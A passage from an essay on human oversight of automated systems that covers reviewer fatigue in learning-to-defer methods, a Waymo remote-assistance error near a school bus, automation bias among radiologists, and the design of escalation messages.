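Alves and colleagues also argue against Mozannar and Sontag's approach of training the classifier together with the hand-over rule. Joint training can leave the classifier less accurate on the cases that would be handed over. If a backlog then makes staff unavailable, the classifier has to decide the cases it handles worst.

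Fatigue is also a problem, because each escalation can make the reviewer less reliable on the next one. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who approves or blocks an AI agent's actions. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the system escalated 64 to 72 percent of all actions, depending on the reviewer's capacity. Turan assumed that reviewers become less reliable after a certain number of cases and did not measure fatigue, so the result shows only that escalating some actions can be safer than escalating all of them if reviewers tire in this way.

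There is some direct evidence that reviewers' performance changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72 percent in the late morning. This is an increase in false alarms, not in missed cancers, so it doesn't establish that tired reviewers miss more dangerous cases.

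Turan credits FALCON with the idea of an expert who tires. FALCON's fatigue curves are based on psychological research. Mou and colleagues describe what appears to be the same method, which models the expert's accuracy as a function of the work done so far and learns when to defer within a fixed budget. In this model, people first improve as they settle into a task and then decline.

Mou and colleagues' own method uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and doesn't assume any particular curve. The network receives each new case along with whether the expert's last checked answer was right, then estimates whether the expert or the classifier is more likely to be right at that moment.

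The researchers tested the new method on photographs, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. Accuracy rose from 90.4, 91.5 and 93.9 percent with ordinary deferral to 93.7, 93.7 and 94.8 percent with the new method. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, although 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the smallest. On chest X-rays, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.79 to 0.84 with an expert who tired over each working day. The researchers had exaggerated this fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

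Most of the improvement on photographs came from knowing when in a session the expert tends to do badly. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the method lost at most 0.36 percentage points. A simple timetable of breaks and lighter shifts might therefore achieve part of the gain. Feedback mattered more when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

The method has a serious weakness with rare dangers. When the expert tires, it returns more cases to the classifier, based on a comparison with the classifier's own estimated accuracy, which can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. It would be safer to pass such cases to a rested colleague and give the classifier only routine ones. Mou and colleagues also note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert has recovered, and that records of an expert's mistakes could be used to monitor employees.

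### Does the reviewer know more?

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, recorded no crash in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and has not yet determined a cause.

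The car had escalated the right case and was already acting safely when it sent the request, but the human answer made the outcome worse. Waymo later told Senator Markey's office that its cars can reject a remote suggestion, but this one had followed the wrong answer. One possible safeguard is to require a second person to confirm a "no" before the car moves, while a "yes" would keep it where it is. That would double the work for some requests, which reviewers could handle on a normal day but not during a surge.

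A person is most likely to improve on the model when they have information it lacks, like the inspector who has seen the cracked dam or a dispatcher who knows that the power is out. A reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has to rely on general knowledge and judgement, which may or may not be better than the model's on a strange case. Relevant experience matters too. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, and the company requires them to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. Nobody has shown that this contributed to the error in Austin, where the assistant was in the United States.

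A reviewer's average accuracy is based mostly on familiar cases, so the operator needs a separate record of how the reviewer does on unfamiliar ones and what the model would have done. Unfamiliar cases are scarce, so realistic drills may be the only way to collect enough of them.

The information that comes with the request can also bias the reviewer's answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. This is a good reason to ask for the reviewer's own judgement before revealing the model's answer, when there is time.

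Uncertainty information is harder to withhold, since it is the reason for the request. A bare alarm, or a value such as ν = 3, gives a hydrologist little to act on. A more useful message would be that the river has about a one in a thousand chance of overtopping the levee, that no past day had similar rainfall, and that an upstream gauge stopped reporting at 3 am. It would also include a deadline and the default action, such as issuing a precautionary warning at 6 am if nobody answers. The right response depends on the reason for the alarm. Someone may need to make a phone call or visit the site if a gauge has stopped reporting, whereas sandbags are more appropriate if the river is naturally prone to extremes.

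It is uncertain whether such a message would improve reviewers' decisions. The tests of DeCCaF and the drift method don't show whether it would, because no one in those tests saw a predictive distribution and then decided what to do.
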